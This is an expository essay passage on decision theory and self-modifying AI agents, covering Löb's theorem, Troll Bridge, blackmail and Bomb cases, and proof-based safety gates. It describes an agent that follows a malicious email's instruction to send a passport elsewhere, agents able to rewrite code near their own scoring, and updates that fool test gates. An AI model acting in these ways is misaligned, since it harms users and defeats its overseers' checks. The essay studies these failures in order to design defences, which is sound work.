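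The case for functional decision theory relies on a similar notion. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that it does best on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that this is a weak argument if they can't define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting. He adds that the best theory to run depends on the world, and that he would want his child to adopt any other theory in a world that burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake. In a comment on the critique, Demski agrees that the original paper should have defined fairness in a simple setting, and suggests single-player games written out as a tree of moves and chance events. Payoffs there depend only on the path through the tree, so these games can't include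 an enforcer.

### Fair problems that a given theory must fail

Provability logic offers an exact definition. Let a and b be the actions of two agents, and let P(a) and P(b) be the outcomes they get in problem P. The problem is fair if one can prove:

> (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

The condition is that agents that act alike get the same outcome. This holds automatically if the problem runs the agent's code to determine its action and doesn't depend on what PA can prove about the agent.

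This definition of fairness rules out the enforcer, but no single theory does best on every remaining problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the idea behind the proof. TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. It treats a decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere.

In the post's variation on Newcomb's problem, a predictor simulates an agent that runs TDT and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The other box always holds $1,000. The predictor then offers both boxes to a real agent. If the real agent also runs TDT, it knows that its choice matches the simulated agent's, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that runs another theory can work out that the closed box is full, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

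A second problem makes the gap much larger. The predictor works out which of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie, and puts a million dollars there. The TDT agent's best option is to pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Everyone else can see that this creates a tie, so they take box 1.

Commenters objected that the agents don't face the same problem, because only the TDT agent has to consider that it might be the simulation. One suggested a version that treats two theories alike, in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal one. The causal agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes only the closed one, so the closed box is full half the time. The TDT agent gets $500,000 on average and the causal agent gets $501,000. Another commenter replied that the causal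 agent is still making a mistake, which just costs it less than it costs the TDT agent. If the causal agent took only the closed box, that box would always be full and the agent would get $1 million.

An "evil" decision problem removes these complications. It works out what a given theory would do in that very problem, which the self-reference behind Löb's theorem makes possible, and gives the best outcome to any agent that does something else. For modal UDT, with two actions and payoffs of 10 and 5, it looks like this:

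```
def U():
    b = the action modal UDT takes in this problem
    if the agent takes b: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

1. When modal UDT is the agent, its action is b by definition. PA can prove this, so it proves that modal UDT gets 5.
2. Modal UDT first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 10. If it found one, it would take that action and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. There is no such proof.
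3. It then looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5. PA proves this, because modal UDT gets 5 whatever it does. It takes action 1.
4. A program that always takes action 2 gets 10.

The problem is fair by the formal definition. The value of b depends only on modal UDT, not on which agent is playing, so every agent that takes action 2 gets 10. The same construction works against any theory written in this language, and a program that always gives the same answer does better than each theory on that theory's own evil problem.

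Modal UDT fails here because PA can't prove which action it takes. If PA proved that it takes action 1, PA would also prove, by explosion, that action 2 yields 10, and modal UDT would take action 2. If we add to the agent's proof system the true axiom that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, the stronger agent takes action 2 and gets 10, because the problem still refers to the old version of the agent. A suitable true axiom exists for every provably fair problem, but each stronger agent has its own evil problem. An evil problem therefore depends on a fact slightly beyond what the targeted theory can prove, and an agent that can prove more may find the problem easy.

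Axioms do not help when the environment itself relies on proofs about the agent. Suppose two problems offer the same two actions, but the first gives a good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second if PA proves that it takes action 2. A different constant program wins each problem, but no modal decision theory wins both. Such a theory chooses its action based on what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, everything the theory checks would be provable, so it would choose the same action in both problems. PA can verify this. If the theory won both, PA would prove that it acts differently in them, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

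These two problems are not fair by the formal definition. If two agents both take action 1 but PA can prove this of only one of them, only that one gets the good outcome.

### Blackmail that depends on the agent's answer

In the blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher reads the agent's code, as an enforcer does, but only to predict whether the agent will pay. The researcher treats an agent that would refuse out of stubbornness the same as one that would refuse after long calculation, so the problem is decision-determined. The sums are in millions of dollars, and the losses of 150 are minimums.

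| Agent's policy | Researcher's action | Agent's result | Researcher's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Deploys the virus | −100 | +100 |
| Refuse | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Deploys the virus by mistake | −150 | −150 |

The last row shows why the researcher needs the code. If p is the probability that the agent will pay, the threat has an expected value of 100p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 60%. A researcher who dislikes risk will want to be much surer than that, and so won't make the threat without a reliable way to learn that the agent pays.

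Refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher always threatens agents that pay, and threatens refusing agents by mistake with probability e. Paying then costs 100 and refusing costs 150e on average, so refusing is better if e is below two-thirds. In the rare case of a mistaken threat, though, the refusing agent loses 150 instead of the 100 it would have lost by paying.

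Causal decision theory recommends paying once the virus is in place, but it also recommends building agents that refuse. The agent with the alphabetical boxes solved its problem by rewriting itself in time, but Soares and Fallenstein show that the same approach may fail here. In their Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to modify itself. The researcher then decides whether to deploy the virus, and takes this chance into account when making the prediction.

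A causal agent sees no reason to make the change, because the researcher is examining an old copy whose behavior the agent can no longer causally affect. If the copy would modify itself to refuse, the agent is safe anyway. If not, the attack will come, and an agent that refuses to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent certain that the copy would leave itself unmodified would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher correctly predicts that the agent will pay, and attacks.

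A causal agent that chooses a whole policy in advance still pays, because it treats the old copy's choice as separate from its own. It would refuse only if it recognized that the same algorithm produces both choices. The proof-based agent described earlier avoids this problem because it can prove that if it refuses, the researcher's copy will refuse too.

### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's Bomb case uses the same kind of prediction to argue against functional decision theory. Someone must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there after simulating the person and seeing the simulation take Right. If the simulation had taken Left, she would have put nothing in the box. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining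 all this. The person is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so they gain nothing from a reputation for taking Left.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend Right. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because it evaluates each possible output of the person's decision procedure as if the procedure gave that output everywhere it runs, including in the simulation. If the procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and the person would save $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation worse than the strangest advice of the rival theories. Under his proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who is certain of the situation and of what each option will bring should take the option with the highest payoff. The person can see the bomb, so they know that taking Left means a horrible death and taking Right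 means losing only $100.

Demski defends the recommendation to take Left by comparing policies chosen before the predictor runs the simulation. Taking Right always costs $100, while taking Left is free and kills the person only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of one in a trillion trillion. Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski likens complaining about the bomb to losing a bet at excellent odds and then calling the bet irrational. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that the odds in that account should decide which policy is best.

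MacAskill sees no reason to judge a choice by probabilities that the person now knows are out of date. Suppose I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By my earlier probabilities avocado is better, yet I should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by those earlier probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich I turn out to like, since a policy can use new information. Bomb differs because what the person would do on seeing the bomb affects whether the bomb is there.

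Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the simulated person sees an empty Left box, they take it, and the predictor should leave the box empty. A real person who sees a bomb then knows the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. The conflict arises only if the simulation also sees a bomb. In that case, the person can't tell whether they are the simulation, whose choice decides whether there will be a bomb, or the real person, who will burn if they take Left. Someone who cares only about their own survival might reason that a simulation is about to end anyway, and take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking one of the people in them as "me".

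One reply was that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the person in the story has made no such commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) takes up this point and treats such cases as cooperation with one's past self. It keeps the practical recommendations but no longer presents them as a theory of rational choice.

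MacAskill proposes judging acts and agents separately, both by their expected causal effects. Taking Right can then be the rational act even if it would have been better to be someone who takes Left. Demski answers that causal and evidential decision theory would often recommend that an agent switch to functional decision theory before facing later problems, while functional decision theory recommends that an agent keep using it. This is an advantage for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't settle what a person should do on seeing the bomb, which is the choice Guaranteed Payoffs concerns.

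There is also a dispute over when two machines run the same procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The prediction matches the calculator's answer because both depend on addition. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it computes the same function depends on what the sign means there, and he thinks nothing in the machine itself determines this. Demski accepts this as a serious challenge but thinks other theories also need an account of which computation a physical system performs.

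Academic philosophers have mostly sided with the critics. *On Functional Decision Theory* reports that a journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper after two rounds of review, and *Functional Decision Theory*, a hostile blog post from June 2026, says the theory has at most a handful of academic supporters.

Bomb is a logic bomb in the working sense, since a fact about the person's decision procedure triggers the harm. But the predictor learns that fact by simulation, and neither she nor the person searches for a proof. Löb's theorem plays no part, and the prediction doesn't come true because someone acts on it. The predictor would place the same bomb for a program whose only instruction is "take Right" as for an elaborate reasoner that takes Right. The scenario also requires that the predictor can be wrong. As Demski points out, if she couldn't, someone who would take Left on seeing a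 bomb could never see one, and the question would become how to treat a logically impossible situation.

### Is Troll Bridge fair?

The pure-logic version of Troll Bridge passes the formal test. Its code checks only whether the agent crosses and whether PA is inconsistent. The second condition doesn't depend on the agent, so every agent that crosses gets the same payoff. PA is consistent, so a program that always crosses gets 10, while the agent that finds the Löbian proof doesn't cross and gets 0. By Yudkowsky's standard, this loss counts against the agent.

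Those who call the problem unfair can reply that the troll checks the same system the agent reasons in. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent to the agent's system, modal UDT proves directly from the troll's code that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. But a new troll can blow up the bridge if the enlarged system is inconsistent, and the same proof then stops the stronger agent from crossing. Every agent of this kind has its own troll, much as every theory has its own evil problem, so critics can argue that a theory shouldn't be blamed for failing a test it was bound to fail.

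An evil problem exists for every theory in the language, so failing one can't count in favour of a rival that fails another. Agents that treat a proved implication as decisive fail Troll Bridge, but the agent in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory learns to cross, and Demski's proposed counterfactuals would also allow crossing. Failing Troll Bridge is therefore informative, even though the troll is so well suited to the agent it punishes.

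The version with probabilities fails the formal test because the troll blows up the bridge only if a particular line of the agent's code made it cross, so two agents that both cross can get different payoffs. Nozick's predictor similarly penalized a person for deciding by coin toss. The trolls that punish crossing by default or while exploring fail for the same reason.

A defender can point out that the agent with probabilities never acts on the forbidden line. It gets 0 for staying, as any agent would, and it would have got 10 if it had crossed because it expected to gain. Demski requires the problem to leave the agent some good reason to cross, and this troll does. His requirement is looser than Yudkowsky's because it lets the environment inspect an agent's reasons. It also makes fairness depend on which reasons are good, which decision theorists disagree about. Gibbard and Harper could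 use the same requirement against Newcomb's problem, since they think nobody has a good reason to turn down a thousand dollars.

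## What these cases mean for the design of AI agents

An agent that can rewrite itself, or build another agent to replace it, has to decide whether each new version is safe. Small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million rewrites is about 63%. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post presenting Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on agents that build successors, gives this accumulation of risk as the reason to be interested in proofs. Statistical tests leave some risk at every step. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, further steps add no risk. But Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that demands such proofs.

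### The Löbian obstacle

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares derive the problem for an agent much like the meliorizer, which takes an alternative to its fallback action only if it has a proof. A second program, the suggester, proposes the alternative and must supply a proof, in some theory T, that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the fallback.

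Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, perhaps with a cleverer suggester. The agent would like to approve the successor by the same argument:

1. The successor will either take its own fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
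2. Suppose T proves that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the present one. The successor then does well enough whenever it uses its fallback.
3. In the other case, T can show only that the successor has a *proof* that its action is good. To conclude that the action is good, T needs □P → P, where P says that the action is at least as good as the fallback.
4. If the successor also uses T, Löb's theorem applies. T proves □P → P only if it already proves P.
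5. The agent doesn't know which action its successor will choose, so it needs step 3 for every possible action. T would then have to prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy of all.

The agent therefore can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite by this argument. This is the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms that step 3 needs. But after seven rewrites the successor uses T₀, and the argument can't justify another rewrite. Starting with a stronger theory in the sequence only postpones this.

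The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In effect, its fallback is to keep its present code. Fallenstein and Soares point out a second difficulty, which is that the machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might accept a proof of anything, including, by luck, a proof in favour of the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code.

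### Too much trust

If an agent is given an axiom that its successors' proofs are reliable, and the successors use the same theory, then the resulting theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example that needs almost no logic to show what can go wrong.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting is fine. The agent waits, reasons the same way at every later moment, and never presses the button.

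This procrastination paradox fits the working definition of a logic bomb, since an argument about the agent's own future reasoning leads it to fail at its only goal. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids this failure. It can't prove that its later self's argument would be correct, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. The same obstacle prevents harmless rewrites, so any remedy that allows those rewrites has to avoid bringing back the procrastination.

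Fallenstein found a partial remedy, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory can prove that certain statements are true if the next theory proves them. These are statements that a checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent using these theories can justify an unlimited number of successive rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a discounted sum of utilities, but they still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

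### What holds for agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but this left open whether agents that reason probabilistically do trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch three theorems on this question. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it over time.

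Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves identically from the outside without modifying anything. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron, because its policy already includes the behaviour that the rewiring would have produced. If the two policies have the same expected utility, the agent never strictly prefers the one with self-modification.

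Demski and colleagues assume the equal utility, and call this assumption policy fairness. It rules out an enforcer that punishes agents for their code. They think every theorem of this kind needs a similar assumption, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for keeping their properties.

The theorem shows little about trust, because the agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to rely on a later decision. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set a stricter requirement, the "Vingean principle", that a result allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do and has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides.

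UDT 1.0 comes closer because it chooses a response to each observation separately, but those choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice and then presses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self pressed red with a probability above two-thirds, it presses red. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The second theorem therefore assumes that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself comes almost directly from that assumption.

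The third theorem says that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- **Fine-grained fairness:** a self-modification is worth as much as its harmless lookalike together with already having the behaviour it would install.
- **Limited self-modification:** each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further modification.
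- **Faith in joint argmax:** if the agent knows only that its other response will belong to the best pair of actions, it expects at least as much as it would from the best pair named explicitly.
- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the response it will choose for the other observation does belong to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions result.

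The proof compares self-modification with making the best ordinary choice now and leaving the other decision to the agent's usual procedure. The first two assumptions imply that self-modification is worth no more than the best pair of actions. The other three imply that the agent expects at least as much without modifying itself.

This barely meets the Vingean principle. Faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also relies on expectations about the agent's own expectations, which are hard to define without contradiction. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe.

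The theorems have two further limits. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent, and the theorems don't rule out self-modification in that case. An agent can also preserve bad properties as faithfully as good ones.

Avoiding the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem also doesn't necessarily prevent the procrastination paradox. Paul Christiano and others devised a system that avoids the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox affects it in almost the same form.

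### A weakness that a capable system might keep

One might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice and repair any flaw in its way of choosing. Stephen Casper argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that this needn't happen. His Achilles Heel hypothesis is that a system could match or exceed human intelligence and still make obviously bad decisions in a few unusual situations. To count as an Achilles heel, a weakness must meet four conditions:

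- **Implantability:** design or training can introduce it.
- **Stability:** it remains in the system over time.
- **Impairment:** it causes failures in certain niche situations.
- **Subtlety:** it does little or no harm to performance in ordinary ones.

The hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build highly capable systems with such flaws.

Casper surveys nine candidate weaknesses, including Löbian pitfalls. These pitfalls are subtle because they cause failures only when the agent encounters a spurious proof or a troll that can read its code. Casper thinks the most promising way to introduce one would be to teach the system a certain way of reasoning, but adds that this might not be stable.

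Casper argues that a system that understands decision theory well, perhaps from reading papers like his, may recognise its own weakness and work around it. It may also build a successor that lacks the flaw, since the successor's training need not repeat whatever introduced it. He also argues that an agent with any decision theory that is useful at all can recognise the theory's mistakes by using it to choose which theory to run. For example, an evidential agent who could switch to causal decision theory before facing the smoking lesion would do so. Casper sees no special reason to expect one coherent set of principles behind all of a system's choices, so he recommends testing for particular weaknesses instead of assuming them.

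Some of the earlier cases suggest that a flaw could last longer than this, because an agent repairs only the flaws that its own reasoning recognizes. In Retro Blackmail, a causal agent turns down the chance to become one that refuses to pay, and the proof-based agent at the troll's bridge doesn't regard staying off the bridge as a mistake.

Casper suggests that weaknesses of this kind might help people contain a misaligned system, but his doubts about stability apply there too.

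### Does any of this matter for real agents?

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, Critch says he does not think the strange results are just a problem with formal logic. In his view, we should expect to find such surprises in logical systems first, because they are the first self-reflective systems simple enough for people to prove theorems about. He expects an AI that understands its own source code as well as its engineers do to behave very strangely, unless people learn much more about such agents before building one. The procrastinating agent gives his view some support, because its mistake requires only trust in its own later reasoning.

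Self-reference also causes trouble for automated checks that don't involve proof search. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, that accepts or rejects each update to an AI system. They use the same trick as Cohen's contradictory virus to construct an update that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so any gate that always gives an answer is wrong about some update. Making the gate random or hiding its code doesn't remove the problem. The result supports only the general claim that self-reference is hard to keep out, because it involves no self-fulfilling proof and doesn't show that real updates will behave this way.

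Bill Hibbard, one of the critics, observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. He calls logical certainty about the world an illusion, because a proof about an agent's surroundings depends on assumed probabilities and even on the assumption that the agent's memory works. He also argues that Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern theories about infinitely many objects, whereas the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. A theory about a finite domain is consistent, and a mechanical procedure can in principle decide every statement in it.

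The first objection is strong against any claim that proof-based agents resemble today's systems. The finite-domain argument is weaker. Hibbard notes that a finite theory can't express its own consistency, because that is a statement about all proofs. This avoids the contradiction, but it means the agent can't state the general principle that whatever its successor proves is true. Instead, it would have to check each successor in detail, which may be impossible if the successor is more intelligent than the agent.

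This problem is often compared to the one posed by Rice's theorem, which engineers get round by writing programs in a form that is easy to analyse. An agent at the start of a long line of successors can't do this for a design that doesn't exist yet. It needs a general argument that careful builders produce careful builders, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such an argument.

Even *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls its subject "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". It compares the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which doesn't produce a working chess program, though someone who can't give that description hasn't understood the game. A commenter there asked for a reason to think this model of an agent was more relevant than ten billion others. Another comment defends work on Löb's theorem as a precise place to start,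 but concedes that it is neither obvious nor certain that the work brings anyone closer to a safe AI.

There is no public evidence that any deployed agent chooses its actions by searching for proofs about itself, though some of the abilities this would require now exist. AI agents can write very large machine-checked proofs, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues, and language models can often predict a program's behaviour from its code. Formal verification, which means proving properties of software, is still rare in production systems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on using language models to write such proofs.

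The closest research system is probably *Lean4Agent* (2026), which models the workflow of a language-model agent in Lean and checks whether its steps fit together. In tests with five leading models, workflows that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed. A companion program uses the results of the check to revise workflows, and these revisions improved performance on software tasks by a further 7.47%. Proofs about the agent shape its design, but the agent doesn't pick its next action by proving what that action will be.

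It is also unclear how soon searching for such proofs would cause problems for an agent. As a first experiment, Levine proposes writing two small proof-searching programs in a weak logic and recording the shortest search limit at which they cooperate. If that limit were far beyond any practical search, self-fulfilling proofs would matter much less.

### What a proof may authorise

The failing agents mostly act on proofs about themselves. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would be worse, and it never tests that proof by taking the ten. A designer can avoid this by making the agent choose an action only on the basis of proofs about what that action does, and ignore proofs that other actions are bad.

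*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system of roughly this kind for AI agents that book services or make payments. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only access to the outside world. Before each tool call, the agent must prove that the call respects an agreed contract, whatever the tool does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if it is valid.

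In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, following instructions in a malicious email, it tries to send the passport to a different address. Both calls fail because the statements the agent would have to prove are false. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or recognize that the email is malicious.

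No Löbian argument arises here, because the statement describes what the call would do and doesn't mention whether the agent will make it. Declining to book a hotel doesn't make it true that the booking would have been within budget. The proofs also don't have to cover the agent's reasoning or future plans, so the guarantee holds even for a malicious agent.

The guarantee covers only what the contract requires, and it holds only if the tools are described accurately. For example, a contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved the main results in Lean but leave for later work whether agents can find the necessary proofs in time.

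When agents read each other's code, it is harder to exclude proofs about their own choices. The designer can still choose which action such a proof triggers, which is cooperation in DUPOC and defection in CUPOD.

### Who chooses the statement and who checks it

Checking that a proof is valid is not enough if an untrusted program also influences what the proof is about, as Slepnev's malicious proof searcher showed.

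In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the Airlock writes the statement, and the agent supplies only the proof. This division is also practical because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the party relying on the agent sets a policy, and the agent attaches a short certificate to its action to show that the action complies.

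The separation matters most when an agent can edit its own code. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites itself while trying to prove theorems. Because the agent could also rewrite code close to the scoring, the final score doesn't depend on anything it reports about its own success. A program that the agent can't change rechecks each proof against the original statement and rejects certain commands that would let the agent swap in an easier theorem.

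An agent choosing a successor could rely on a fixed checker instead of trusting its own logic, but someone has to decide what the checker tests. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the Löbian obstacle by judging a successor on its behaviour over a limited period instead of requiring a full proof. The time limit also blocks the self-referential update of Moser and colleagues, because an update that runs the whole check inside itself can't finish in time.

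But Moser and colleagues show that a time limit can hide a loss of ability. Suppose a system solves all 20 tasks in a test, each too slowly to count. Every update makes it fast at one more task and unable to do another. After ten updates, its measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Each update met the gate's criterion because it raised the measured score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit.

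### What happens without a proof

An agent that needs a proof before it acts will often not have one. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements never accepts a bad update if its logic is sound, but rejects infinitely many good ones. What the agent does by default when it has no proof is therefore a large part of its design.

Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting from "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world. In the travel example, a rejected call has no effect, and if the agent hasn't finished within 30 days, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the €300 it was holding for the agency. Doing nothing works for bookings and for most rewrites of an agent's code, but not for an agent driving a car in traffic, where it can cause a crash.

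The default can also be wrong for the goal. If the agent with the button waited by default, a failed proof search would leave the button unpressed. Fallenstein and Soares make pressing the button the default, so an agent that can't prove that waiting is safe presses it at once.
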